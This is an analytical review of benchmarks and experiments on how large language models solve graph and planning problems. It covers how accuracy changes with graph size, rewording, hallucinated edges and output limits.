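A much wider range of sizes appears in GraphGym, the benchmark that *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduced in August 2026. Its 202 tasks use graphs with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes. For sparse graphs, the text grows from about 200 tokens to 1,000, 9,000 and 117,000. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers when models had to reason in text. The DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama rows each average four models:

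| Model or family | 10 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.5 | 57.6 | 34.4 | 20.2 |
| Gemma | 84.8 | 58.4 | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek | 72.3 | 38.3 | 18.4 | 6.8 |
| Nemotron | 70.1 | 28.7 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen | 53.5 | 29.8 | 14.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama | 35.7 | 19.9 | 10.9 | 6.7 |

Even in the 10-node column, scores are well below 100%, partly because nearly three quarters of the tasks combine two, three or four simpler ones. A task might ask for a shortest path that meets a condition the model has to work out first. Averaged over all graph sizes, the score was 39.6% for single tasks and 25.1% for combinations of four.

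The columns don't contain exactly the same tasks, because the developers abandoned any graph that took longer than ten minutes to generate. The tasks missing at 10,000 nodes are probably among the more complicated ones, so the true decline may be somewhat steeper than the table suggests. Some tasks have yes-or-no answers, so lucky guesses could make up part of the remaining score on the largest graphs. The results are also weak evidence about the leading models of August 2026, because the only proprietary model tested, o4-mini, was more than a year old by then.

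GT Bench, the benchmark in *GTA* (September 2026), has 24 kinds of problem and 105,600 examples, counting each text format separately. Its eight models each answered 10,000 questions:

| Model | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 60.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 58.2 | 30.4 |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 85.6 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 96.3 | 64.1 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 98.7 | 75.1 |

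All the models took the same test, so the results are good evidence of progress between generations. Within about a year, reasoning models had almost perfect scores on the easy set and had more than doubled GPT-4o's score on the hard one.

*GTA*'s split into easy and hard sets is poor evidence about the effect of graph size, because "hard" doesn't mean "large" here. *GTA* puts four kinds of problem in the hard set whatever the type of graph, including counting all the cycles, and two kinds in the easy set, including checking whether two nodes are connected. The other kinds count as easy on sparse graphs and trees and as hard on dense graphs. The connection questions use 15 to 40 nodes, while the cycle-counting questions use only 6 to 10. But if all 10 nodes have edges to one another, there are 556,014 cycles to count. To answer a connection question on 40 nodes, a model only has to follow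 edges outward from one node until it reaches the other or runs out of edges. The number of nodes is therefore a useful measure of difficulty within one task but not across tasks.

Some dense graphs are also easier than their label implies. Averaged over models and text formats, accuracy on dense graphs was 83.4% for deciding whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists and 30.1% for finding the size of the largest clique. Dense random graphs are far above the density at which Hamiltonian cycles become likely, so almost all of them have one, and a model that always answers yes would score well unless the testers balance the yes and no cases.

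### GraphWalks and the newest models

For models released after GPT-5.5, the available scores come mostly from a simpler test, GraphWalks, which OpenAI includes in its release posts. One version asks for a breadth-first search, which works outward from a starting node one step at a time. According to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k*, the model must return the nodes reachable at a specified depth. Another version asks only for a node's "parents", the nodes with an edge leading to it. OpenAI measures problem size by prompt length, up to 256,000 tokens or up to a million.

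The score, called F1, gives partial credit. It is twice the number of correctly named nodes, divided by the number of nodes the model names plus the number it should have named. If the right answer has ten nodes and the model names eight of them plus two wrong ones, the score is 16/20, or 80%. GraphGym's exact scoring would count the same answer as wrong, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

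OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, give these scores:

| Model | Search, 256,000 | Search, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 82.8 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7 | 77.1 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 41.2 | – | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9 | – | 93.6 | – |
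| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | – | – |

On prompts of a million tokens, OpenAI's best search score rose from 9.4% to 77.1% over two model releases. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at both prompt lengths. Every model with search scores at both lengths still did worse on the longer prompts, but the drop shrank from 53 points for GPT-5.4 to 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

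These prompts are far longer than those in GraphArena, which took at most about 6,000 tokens. The task is much simpler, though, because breadth-first search involves no backtracking. A high score therefore shows that a model can read and keep track of a very long text accurately, but not that it could color a graph of that size or find a Hamiltonian path in it.

OpenAI's release post for its next-generation model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), contains no GraphWalks score. The only test in its long-context table is MRCR, which involves finding the right passage among several similar ones. On MRCR prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. Astra would probably beat Sol on GraphWalks too, since that test also depends on finding scattered items in a long text.

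The gap is larger for NP-hard graph problems. GraphArena, NPPC, *MathConstraint*, GraphGym and GT Bench report no scores for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or any later model. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5.5. The scores of 66.9% on *MathConstraint* and especially 7.2% on GraphArena are therefore poor estimates of the limits of present models.

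### How to read a falling curve

A steep fall in accuracy looks like a breakdown: the model can plan on graphs with 10 nodes and can't on graphs with 30. Ordinary slips can produce the same curve. Suppose that a solution takes n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and that a single slip spoils the answer. The whole solution then succeeds with probability p^n:

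| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

In the middle column, the model's accuracy on each step stays the same as problems get longer, but its chance of solving the whole problem falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

The number of steps can also grow faster than the number of nodes. In a graph where every pair of nodes is linked, a method that checks each edge once takes 45 steps for 10 nodes and 190 for 20. If each step is 99% accurate, overall accuracy falls from 64% to 15%.

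We can try this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GraphArena scores. On the polynomial tasks, accuracy fell from 82.2% on the small graphs to 58.7% on the large ones. If reliability per step were constant, the large problems would have to take about 2.7 times as many steps to produce this fall, since 0.822^2.7 is about 0.59. Judging by the middle of each size range, the large graphs had 2.5 to 3 times as many nodes. On the NP-hard tasks, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 7.2%, which would take about 3.6 times as many steps. That is between the growth in the number of nodes (a factor of about 2.4) and the growth in the number of pairs of nodes (a factor of 5 to 6). So even on the NP-hard tasks, a model that carried out a routine procedure with a constant error rate per step would show about the same fall.

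This calculation is rough because the scores average several tasks with different numbers of steps. It also doesn't prove that slips were the cause. The share of feasible but suboptimal answers on the NP-hard tasks rose from 26.6% to 44.7%, and a shortsighted method, such as a greedy rule, explains many of those answers better than misread edges do.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on a 100-step problem from 37% to 90%. A model that solves graphs its predecessor could not may have learned to search, or it may be using the same method with fewer errors per step.

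Real models also deviate from the formula. They can notice and correct mistakes, which makes long solutions more reliable than p^n predicts. The error rate can also change with the length of the text, and GraphWalks provides direct evidence of this. Finding a node's parents requires no planning, only searching the list for edges that end at that node. Yet GPT-5.5's score on this task fell from 90.1% to 58.5% between the two prompt lengths. Its breadth-first search score fell by a similar amount, from 73.7% to 45.4%, so trouble with looking up edges could account for much of that decline. GPT-5.4's score fell by 53 points on breadth-first search, compared with 38 on finding parents. The difference might come from errors accumulating over several rounds of lookup, or from the model losing track of which nodes it had already reached.

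Averages over many tasks can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding steep declines in the harder tasks. In GraphGym, the average score across the six model families fell from 66.7% at 10 nodes to 38.8% at 100. If the number of steps had grown tenfold along with the graph, the formula would give 0.667^10, or less than 2%. The average probably fell less because some tasks need only a few lookups however large the graph is, and these keep the average up even when models almost always fail the longer tasks.

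Repeated attempts offer a partial test of the slip explanation. If slips occur at random, a model that succeeds 37% of the time should get at least one correct answer in five tries about 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) several attempts at three kinds of large problem and used a checker to pick the best answer. Infeasible answers became much less common, as expected if many of them came from random slips. But the share of optimal answers rose only on simpler tasks, such as finding one node from each connected part of a graph. On the more complex tasks the model kept missing the best answer, which suggests a flaw in its method that more tries don't fix. This evidence is not strong, because a model that starts at 3% would reach only about 14% in five tries even if all its failures were random.

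## Changing the wording while keeping the problem

Besides changing the size of a graph, a tester can keep the graph and change the words around it. The aim is to tell reasoning apart from recall, and the argument goes like this:

1. Two prompts pose the same mathematical problem in different words.
2. A model that reasons about the problem itself should solve it equally often in both.
3. The model solves it less often when the words are unfamiliar.
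4. So at least part of its success depends on familiar wording.

Duchnowski and colleagues built their EHOP dataset to apply this argument. Lappin treats their reworded problems as a test outside a model's training domain and counts the results as support for the pattern-recognition view. But the scores Lappin reproduces are all for the textbook wording, so they show the effect of size, not of rewording.

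### How EHOP pairs its problems

Every EHOP instance comes in eight versions. Four of them, one textbook and three everyday, pose the same problem in different words, and the other four are inverted copies in which the rule or the goal is reversed. The textbook version of graph coloring uses nodes and connections. In the everyday versions, the model must split students into groups that separate friends, invite people to birthday parties so that no two exes meet, or assign taekwondo fighters to warm-up rooms away from their opponents. Knapsack becomes a choice of customers at a lemonade stand, sights in Paris or party decorations. The traveling salesman problem becomes an order for daily tasks, an exercise schedule or a seating plan for a round table at the UN.

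In inverted coloring, two nodes may share a color only if they are connected. To keep the solutions the same, the generator also replaces the graph with its complement, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. The five-node graph from earlier links six of its ten pairs of nodes, so its complement links the other four, AD, BD, BE and CE. The coloring A1, B2, C3, D1, E2 gives one color to A and D and another to B and E. Both pairs are connected in the complement, so the coloring obeys the inverted rule. Two colors are still not enough, because one of them would have to cover at least three nodes that are all connected to one another, and the complement is a single chain, A-D-B-E-C, with no triangle.

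In inverted knapsack, the goal is to find the set of items with the lowest total value that reaches a minimum weight. That minimum is the total weight of all the items minus the original capacity, so the right answer is the set of items the original solution left out. In inverted traveling salesman, the goal is to find the longest tour, and each distance d becomes m − d + s, where m is the largest original distance and s is a constant. Every tour of n cities has n legs, so a tour of original length L now has length n(m + s) − L, and the tour that was shortest is now the longest.

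### What the models scored

The table gives the percentage of the random instances that GPT-4o (August 2024), with a chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) solved optimally. The "everyday" columns average the results for the three everyday wordings.

| Problem | Model | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted textbook | Inverted everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring | GPT-4o | 60.7 | 54.2 | 1.3 | 21.8 |
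| Coloring | R1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 | 81.1 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
| Knapsack | R1 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Traveling salesman | GPT-4o | 31.3 | 29.6 | 17.3 | 28.7 |
| Traveling salesman | R1 | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 | 28.9 |

Everyday wording lowered coloring scores only slightly, by 6.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.9 for R1. With 150 instances per version, gaps this small could be partly chance. R1 failed on 13 of the 450 everyday coloring prompts, and 12 of those replies contained no readable answer. Inversion lowered scores far more, by 59.4 points for GPT-4o and 62 for R1.

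The knapsack results don't fit the argument. The gaps between the textbook and inverted versions are small, and models sometimes did better on the inverted one. On the harder set, where the greedy rule fails, GPT-4o solved 18% of the textbook problems and 36.7% of the inverted ones. Duchnowski and colleagues couldn't identify a single cause. One of their suggestions is that inverting knapsack, which reverses both the goal and the limit, may happen to make the task easier.

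R1's accuracy on knapsack problems also varied widely between everyday wordings, which its average doesn't show. It solved 52% of the problems when they were about lemonade sales and 80.7% of the same problems when they were about party decorations. Neither is the textbook wording, so familiarity with textbooks can't explain the difference of almost 29 points.

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models often recite when they appear to reason. They also conclude, from how much reasoning models' scores vary with the way a problem is presented, that these models still lack a robust reasoning mechanism.

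### Whether inversion adds work

The first premise is reasonable for the everyday versions. It is weaker for the inverted ones, which have the same solutions as the originals but need a different procedure. Someone coloring a node under the usual rule looks for a color that none of its neighbors has. Under the inverted rule, they need a color whose nodes are all neighbors of that node, or they have to reconstruct the original graph first. Even a good reasoner could lose some points because of this extra work.

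The last column of the table gives an idea of how many. R1 still solved 81.1% of the inverted coloring problems in everyday words, so reversing the rule lowered its score by about 16 points in everyday words and 62 in textbook words. On the graphs where the greedy rule fails, R1 solved 98% of the textbook problems, 23% of the inverted textbook problems, and 80% to 94% of the inverted everyday problems, depending on the wording.

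The trouble comes mostly from combining textbook words with a changed rule. The everyday prompts explain the reversal by saying that the host now wants the parties to be awkward and only puts two people together if they used to date. The inverted textbook prompt differs from a famous problem by two letters, "unconnected" instead of "connected", so a model that relies on the famous version would be expected to answer the inverted one incorrectly. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a similar effect with a classic probability puzzle whose well-known answer is to switch. After a change that made switching wrong, several models still answered "switch".

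Duchnowski and colleagues considered this explanation and largely rejected it. They counted how many of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal for the textbook version. With a worked example and a chain of thought, the average was only 10%, and they inferred that the failures involved more than misreading a single token. But the share varied widely across the three kinds of problem. It was below 1% for knapsack and traveling salesman, where inversion lowered GPT-4o's score by less than ten points in this condition. For coloring, where inversion eliminated nearly all its correct answers, the share was 28.6%. Without the worked example, the share for coloring was 40.7%, and another 12.3% of the wrong answers obeyed the textbook rule but used too many colors, so solving the wrong problem could explain about half of GPT-4o's failures on inverted coloring in that condition.

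Another possible explanation is the token limit. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's failed direct answers, and 93 had reached the limit of about 10,000 tokens before settling on a solution. On traveling salesman, almost every failed reply contained no readable answer, so differences between wordings may only reflect how quickly R1 got through the problem. The limit doesn't explain the coloring gap, because on inverted textbook coloring 49.3% of R1's replies were complete colorings that broke the rule, and only 12.7% were unreadable.

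Qwen3-32B (2025) shows the opposite pattern. In its thinking mode, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it fell from 77.3% on textbook coloring to 34.7% on the inverted version. All of its failures on the inverted version were unreadable replies rather than answers that broke the rule. Everyday wording barely helped, raising the score to 40.4%. R1 and Qwen3 both have large inversion gaps, but R1's seems to come from falling back on a familiar problem, while Qwen3's seems to come from the token limit.

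### Recognizing the problem behind the words

R1 often named the underlying problem in its chain of thought and then applied knowledge about that problem. It mentioned graph coloring or a closely related problem in 97% of the everyday coloring problems, and the traveling salesman problem in 46% of the everyday versions of that problem.

This can count as recall, since the methods come from training, or as competent abstraction, as with the person doing long division. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a more impressive case. In over a dozen of 70 problems written as logical formulas, with variable names like A13 and A14, Gemini 3.1 worked out that the formulas encoded graph coloring. The paper argues that uncovering hidden structure is itself hard reasoning, but also that such problems no longer test reasoning free of learned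 content, and both points seem right.

The models often failed inverted problems even when they recognized the original problem. R1 mentioned coloring in every inverted textbook problem but solved only 38% of them. When Duchnowski and colleagues told GPT-4o which well-known problem the task resembled, its score rose from 60% to 66% on textbook coloring but fell from 0.7% to zero on the inverted version.

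### Planning problems with disguised names

An older and purer form of rewording comes from automated planning, where researchers rename every action and property in a problem but keep the rules the same. In Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the block-stacking problem, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves".

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early tests, the accuracy of ordinary language models fell to nearly zero on the disguised version, while the first reasoning models still scored 20–30%. In the paper's own tests on 300 four-block puzzles, the disguised wording lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 92% to 18% and that of the reasoning model QwQ-32B (2025) from 96% to 35%.

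QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 different sets of names. It was lowest when the new names formed a coherent story, such as a court case or a year of gardening. When the names were random strings, the model recognized Blocksworld and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000. So a low score on Mystery Blocksworld partly reflects interference from misleading words, not only the lack of helpful ones.

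Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined the lists of numbers the network computes internally for each action name. Over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the lists for the same action under different names became more alike. Inserting the later lists into the early stages of new attempts raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. This is fairly direct evidence that the model builds a representation of what an action does that is partly independent of its name.

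In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) progressively replaced more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without long reasoning, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The sample is small, but plan length can't explain the drop, because the underlying problems and their shortest plans stayed the same.

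The newest models lose much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced all the names with random strings. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

| System | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
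| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software) | 234 | 234 |

With the wording changed, R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Gemini's chains of thought show that it still regularly recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never recognized the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, whereas a much larger drop in the unrecognized domains would be expected if its score depended on recognition.

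However, Gemini wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the disguise still made the work harder. QwQ-32B's results also suggest that misleading words could hurt a model's performance more than the random strings that Corrêa and colleagues used. Even so, the early near-zero scores were a main piece of evidence for the view that language models can't plan, and the best models no longer score that low.

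### Rewording studies with 2026 models

The most recent evidence on graph problems comes from Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* They paired 12 NP-complete problems with close relatives in P, such as three-coloring with two-coloring. One language model rewrote each problem statement, for up to ten rounds, until a panel of four other models failed on it. Automatic checks were supposed to keep the correct answer the same. Another twelve models then answered with Python programs. For the NP-complete problems, their average accuracy fell from 61.4% on the original statements to 41.9% on the final rewrites. For the problems in P, it fell from 86.0% to 56.4%.

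These drops are large, but the rewriting changed more than the wording. It could add true but irrelevant conditions, state limits indirectly, or make a hard problem appear to have an easy shortcut. The process also selected for rewrites that models failed to solve, which could include rewrites that garbled the problem. Three students checked a sample of 480 statements and judged 20 unfaithful to the original. On the NP-complete problems, 44% of the failed test cases were program crashes, which are weak evidence about how a model understood the graph.

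The average is also a poor guide to the performance of the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). Across all the rewrites, it solved 94.4% of the problems in P, including every version of two-coloring, so rewording can have lowered its score on those problems by at most about six points. It solved 68.4% of the NP-complete problems overall and 52.4% of the three-coloring problems.

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, ran a cleaner comparison on small graphs of family relations. One prompt states that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings, then asks how Julia is related to Eric. Its twin defines nuk(x,y) as "x is a parent of y" and wug(x,y) as "x and y are siblings", and states the same facts in those terms. The answer is "aunt" in both. On 500 such pairs, with no visible reasoning before the answer, four models did better with ordinary words:

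| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 |

With a budget of 512 reasoning tokens, the first three models' gaps shrank to about a point or less, mainly because their scores on the invented words rose.

### What a gap can show, and what its absence can show

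Pashby's version of the second premise survives most of the objections. Translating unfamiliar terms is part of solving the problem as posed, so a reliable gap shows that the whole process of reading, working and answering is sensitive to presentation. It doesn't show which part is sensitive, because a model that translated badly and then reasoned soundly from its translation would also have a gap. Sensitivity to presentation is a much weaker conclusion than "the model recites". The effect of the reasoning budget suggests that the smaller models could often do the translation but needed room to write it out.

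If a model scores the same on both versions, its performance doesn't depend on the particular words that the tester changed. The model could still be using a memorized method, since a program that converted every party problem into a graph and then ran greedy coloring would score the same in all the everyday wordings. Equal scores also mean little when a model solves almost everything or almost nothing in both versions.

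A model can also have the same average score on two forms of a problem while solving different instances in each. *ComplexityWorld* (2026) tests models that read images, and presents the same map-coloring problem as a map, as a graph and as a board of adjacent regions. Models solved far fewer problems in all three forms than in the best single form. Some of this gap would occur by chance, since a model that solves 80% of the problems in each form, with independent failures, solves only 51% in all three. Giving the model the *same* form three times would show how much of the gap is due to chance rather than the change of form.

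## Errors of reading, copying and running out of room

A model can pick a sound method for coloring a graph and still give a wrong answer because it misreads an edge, loses track of a color it assigned earlier, or reaches its output limit before it finishes. These errors are not failures to plan, but a checker marks the answers wrong just as it does when the model searches poorly. Telling the causes apart takes further experiments, and two researchers changed their own diagnosis after running some.

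### Edges that are not in the prompt

In early 2025, Heyman and Zylberberg tested six models on graphs of four to eight nodes with two to four colors (*Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*). To measure how hard each colorable graph was, they ran a simple greedy program on it 10,000 times. The program colored the nodes in a partly random order and stopped at the first contradiction. The graph's "greedy score" was the share of runs that succeeded. A low score means a solver will probably have to go back and revise a choice.

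On eight-node graphs with four colors, both reasoning models tested made many more mistakes when the greedy score was low. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from about 3% on graphs with scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to about 10.5% on those below 0.5. For o1-mini (September 2024), it rose from about 4.5% to 16%. Heyman and Zylberberg concluded that reasoning models had improved less at exploring possibilities than at working step by step.

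Heyman and Zylberberg withdrew this explanation later that year in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025). Their first study had compared graphs with different numbers of edges, and models also make more mistakes on colorable graphs with more edges. To separate the effect of edge count from that of the greedy score, they generated new eight-node graphs with 19 or 20 edges and gave 711 colorable ones to the same two models. With the number of edges fixed, the models made fewer mistakes on graphs with low greedy scores. This is the opposite of what weak exploration predicts, and Heyman and Zylberberg couldn't explain it.

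R1's chains of thought sometimes mentioned edges that the prompt didn't list. Suppose a graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D, and every possible edge except AD. Three colors are enough, because A and D can share one. If the model's reasoning includes AD, all four nodes are linked to one another, and it will answer that three colors can't work, which is correct for that graph but not for the one in the prompt.

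They measured how common this was on 500 eight-node graphs, 50 for each number of edges from 14 to 23. Of these, 306 can be colored with four colors. Each problem came in two wordings, one about numbered vertices and one about friends who refuse to wear the same color of shirt. Each model answered each version five times, giving 5,000 replies per model. The test included o1-mini, R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini.

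Nearly every model's main error was to call a colorable graph uncolorable, but error rates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) got more than 10% of the colorable graphs wrong when the problem was worded mathematically and more than 20% when it was worded in terms of friends, while o3-mini at high effort made two errors in 5,000 replies.

Heyman and Zylberberg then searched the false "impossible" replies for invented edges, using scripts and manual review, and checked whether "impossible" would have been right if those edges had existed. These are the highest and lowest shares they report, each for one wording:

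| Model | Wording | False "impossible" replies | Right if the invented edges existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematical | 39 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Friends | 16 | 15 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Mathematical | 143 | 17 |

Invented edges could explain most of R1's and Gemini's errors here, but only about an eighth of Grok's. The counts are approximate minimums, because the scripts probably missed some invented edges. An invented edge in a reply doesn't prove that it caused a wrong answer. Many correct replies contained one too, and sometimes the model noticed the mistake and corrected it.

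The next experiment avoided this problem by using only the final answers. Models had most often invented the edge between the two highest-numbered nodes, 6 and 7 (or between George and Heather, the last two friends in the alphabetical list). Heyman and Zylberberg generated 400 colorable graphs with 20 to 23 edges that could each be made uncolorable by adding one edge. They then generated 400 more that adding edge 6-7 would make uncolorable. Renaming the nodes could turn any graph in the first set into one of the second kind, so a model that read the edges correctly should do about equally well on both. But for almost every model and wording, error rates were higher on the first set than on the original colorable graphs, and higher still on the second. This is much better evidence of misreading than the chains of thought, because the misreading explanation predicted which graphs the models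 would get wrong.

The pattern also held on 500 larger problems with 12 nodes and six colors. On these, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, erred at most a few percent of the time. Most of the errors were again false "impossible" answers, and the most common invented edge was 10-11, between the last two nodes.

Heyman and Zylberberg didn't look for forgotten edges, which are harder to spot. But forgetting an edge would tend to produce colorings with a clash, and those were rare. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may not distinguish well enough between the prompt and their own earlier text. The models they tested came out between September 2024 and spring 2025, so we can infer little about current models from the error rates.

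### Larger graphs and longer names

GrAlgoBench, the benchmark in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, uses much larger graphs. Its 2,700 graphs are pieces of real networks, such as streets, flight routes and links between Wikipedia articles. They cover nine tasks and six size ranges, from 8–15 nodes up to 121–160, with 50 graphs for each combination of task and size. Most models answered each problem eight times. One score grades the model's most common answer, and another counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is right.

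Most models scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. On the generous score, Qwen3-32B (2025) fell from 87% on graphs with 31–50 nodes to 59% at 81–120 nodes and 47% at 121–160. At the largest size, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 50% on the generous score and 36% on the stricter one.

Scores on these nine tasks are weak evidence about planning. Eight of the tasks have polynomial-time algorithms, and eight ask only for a number, such as the total weight of a minimum spanning tree. A model that finds the right tree but makes one mistake in the addition gets the same mark as a model that doesn't know how to start. The checking script also has no tree or path to inspect when the answer is only a number, so the researchers had to look for the causes of errors in the models' working.

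They had o3-mini label the errors in each part of the wrong replies, and three postgraduate students checked a subset. For Qwen3-32B on the "exploration" tasks, 35.3% of the labels were for mistakes in carrying out an algorithm, such as skipping a node or failing to update a value. Only 5.5% were for choosing the wrong algorithm. On the "intuition" tasks the figures were 48.6% and 5.7%. In both groups, more than 21% were for misremembering the graph, by adding or dropping nodes or edges. So the model usually chose a suitable method and then executed it badly or on the wrong graph. (Another 37.7% of the labels on the exploration tasks were for redundancy, which wastes tokens but doesn't make an answer wrong by itself.)

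A larger graph takes more steps to solve and more text to describe. To test the effect of text length alone, the researchers lengthened the node names in 50 graphs, each with 80 nodes and 200 edges, without changing the graphs' structure. The average prompt grew from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. On the task of finding the heaviest triangle, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 100% to 22% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 68% to 10%.

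The search is the same, so its difficulty can't explain these drops. Misreading may explain only some of them, because a model that didn't abbreviate the node names could easily have run out of room. The prompt names two nodes for each of 200 edges and also lists the 80 nodes, so at 64,000 tokens a name must be roughly 130 tokens long. The benchmark limited replies to 32,768 tokens, which is room for about 250 such names.

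### Output limits and early stopping

A reasoning model's chain of thought usually counts toward its output limit, so the model can reach the limit before stating an answer. This happened to Grok 4 (2025) in many cases on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelGraph*, a set of 200 graph problems with a default limit of 16,384 tokens. Grok 4 scored 61% with that limit and 69.5% with a limit of 65,536 tokens.

That difference of 17 problems affects Grok 4's rank. It is thirteenth on the leaderboard with 61%, below its predecessor, Grok 3, with 64%, but would be eighth with 69.5%. Snorkel AI reasonably uses the lower score to keep the results comparable, but the same limit may have lowered other models' scores too. GPT-5.4, a newer model, leads the now archived benchmark with 84.5%.

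Token limits also explain some failures on reworded problems, where R1 and Qwen3-32B often ran out of tokens. But on Yang and colleagues' NP-complete problems, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 seem to have stopped early. As the problems got harder, these models at first wrote more tokens and then fewer. If they had been hitting a limit, their token use would have levelled off there rather than fallen.

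Some of R1's failed replies illustrate this. On a vertex cover problem with 40 nodes, it wrote that checking a certain condition for each edge "would be time-consuming" and instead guessed what the graph was probably like. In another reply, it kept returning to the solution of the worked example in the prompt and suggested that the new answer might be similar, although it had noted that the edges were different.

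### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), made the same rise and fall in token use famous. It uses puzzles instead of written-out graphs, but solving one still means finding a path through a graph, where each node is an arrangement of the pieces and each edge is a legal move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, or 127 for 7 disks and 1,023 for 10. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

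Shojaee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini write out every move in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. All three models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size they also began to write less, although most replies were far below the output limit (64,000 tokens for Claude and R1). The team saw this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

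*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes some 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit. In someone else's replication, a model stopped partway and said it wanted to avoid a very long answer. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the test marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and nearly all the programs were right, though there were few trials.

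The objection about River Crossing is correct. The objection about output limits applies only to the tallest towers, since eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. The programming test is weak evidence because the program is a standard textbook exercise, which a model can reproduce from memory even if it can't keep track of eight disks.

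In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the first illegal or wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. That rules out a lack of space as the main cause, since a list that was only cut short would be correct up to the point where it stopped. It doesn't rule out ordinary slips, because with a 2% chance of error on each move, the first error would come at move 50 on average.

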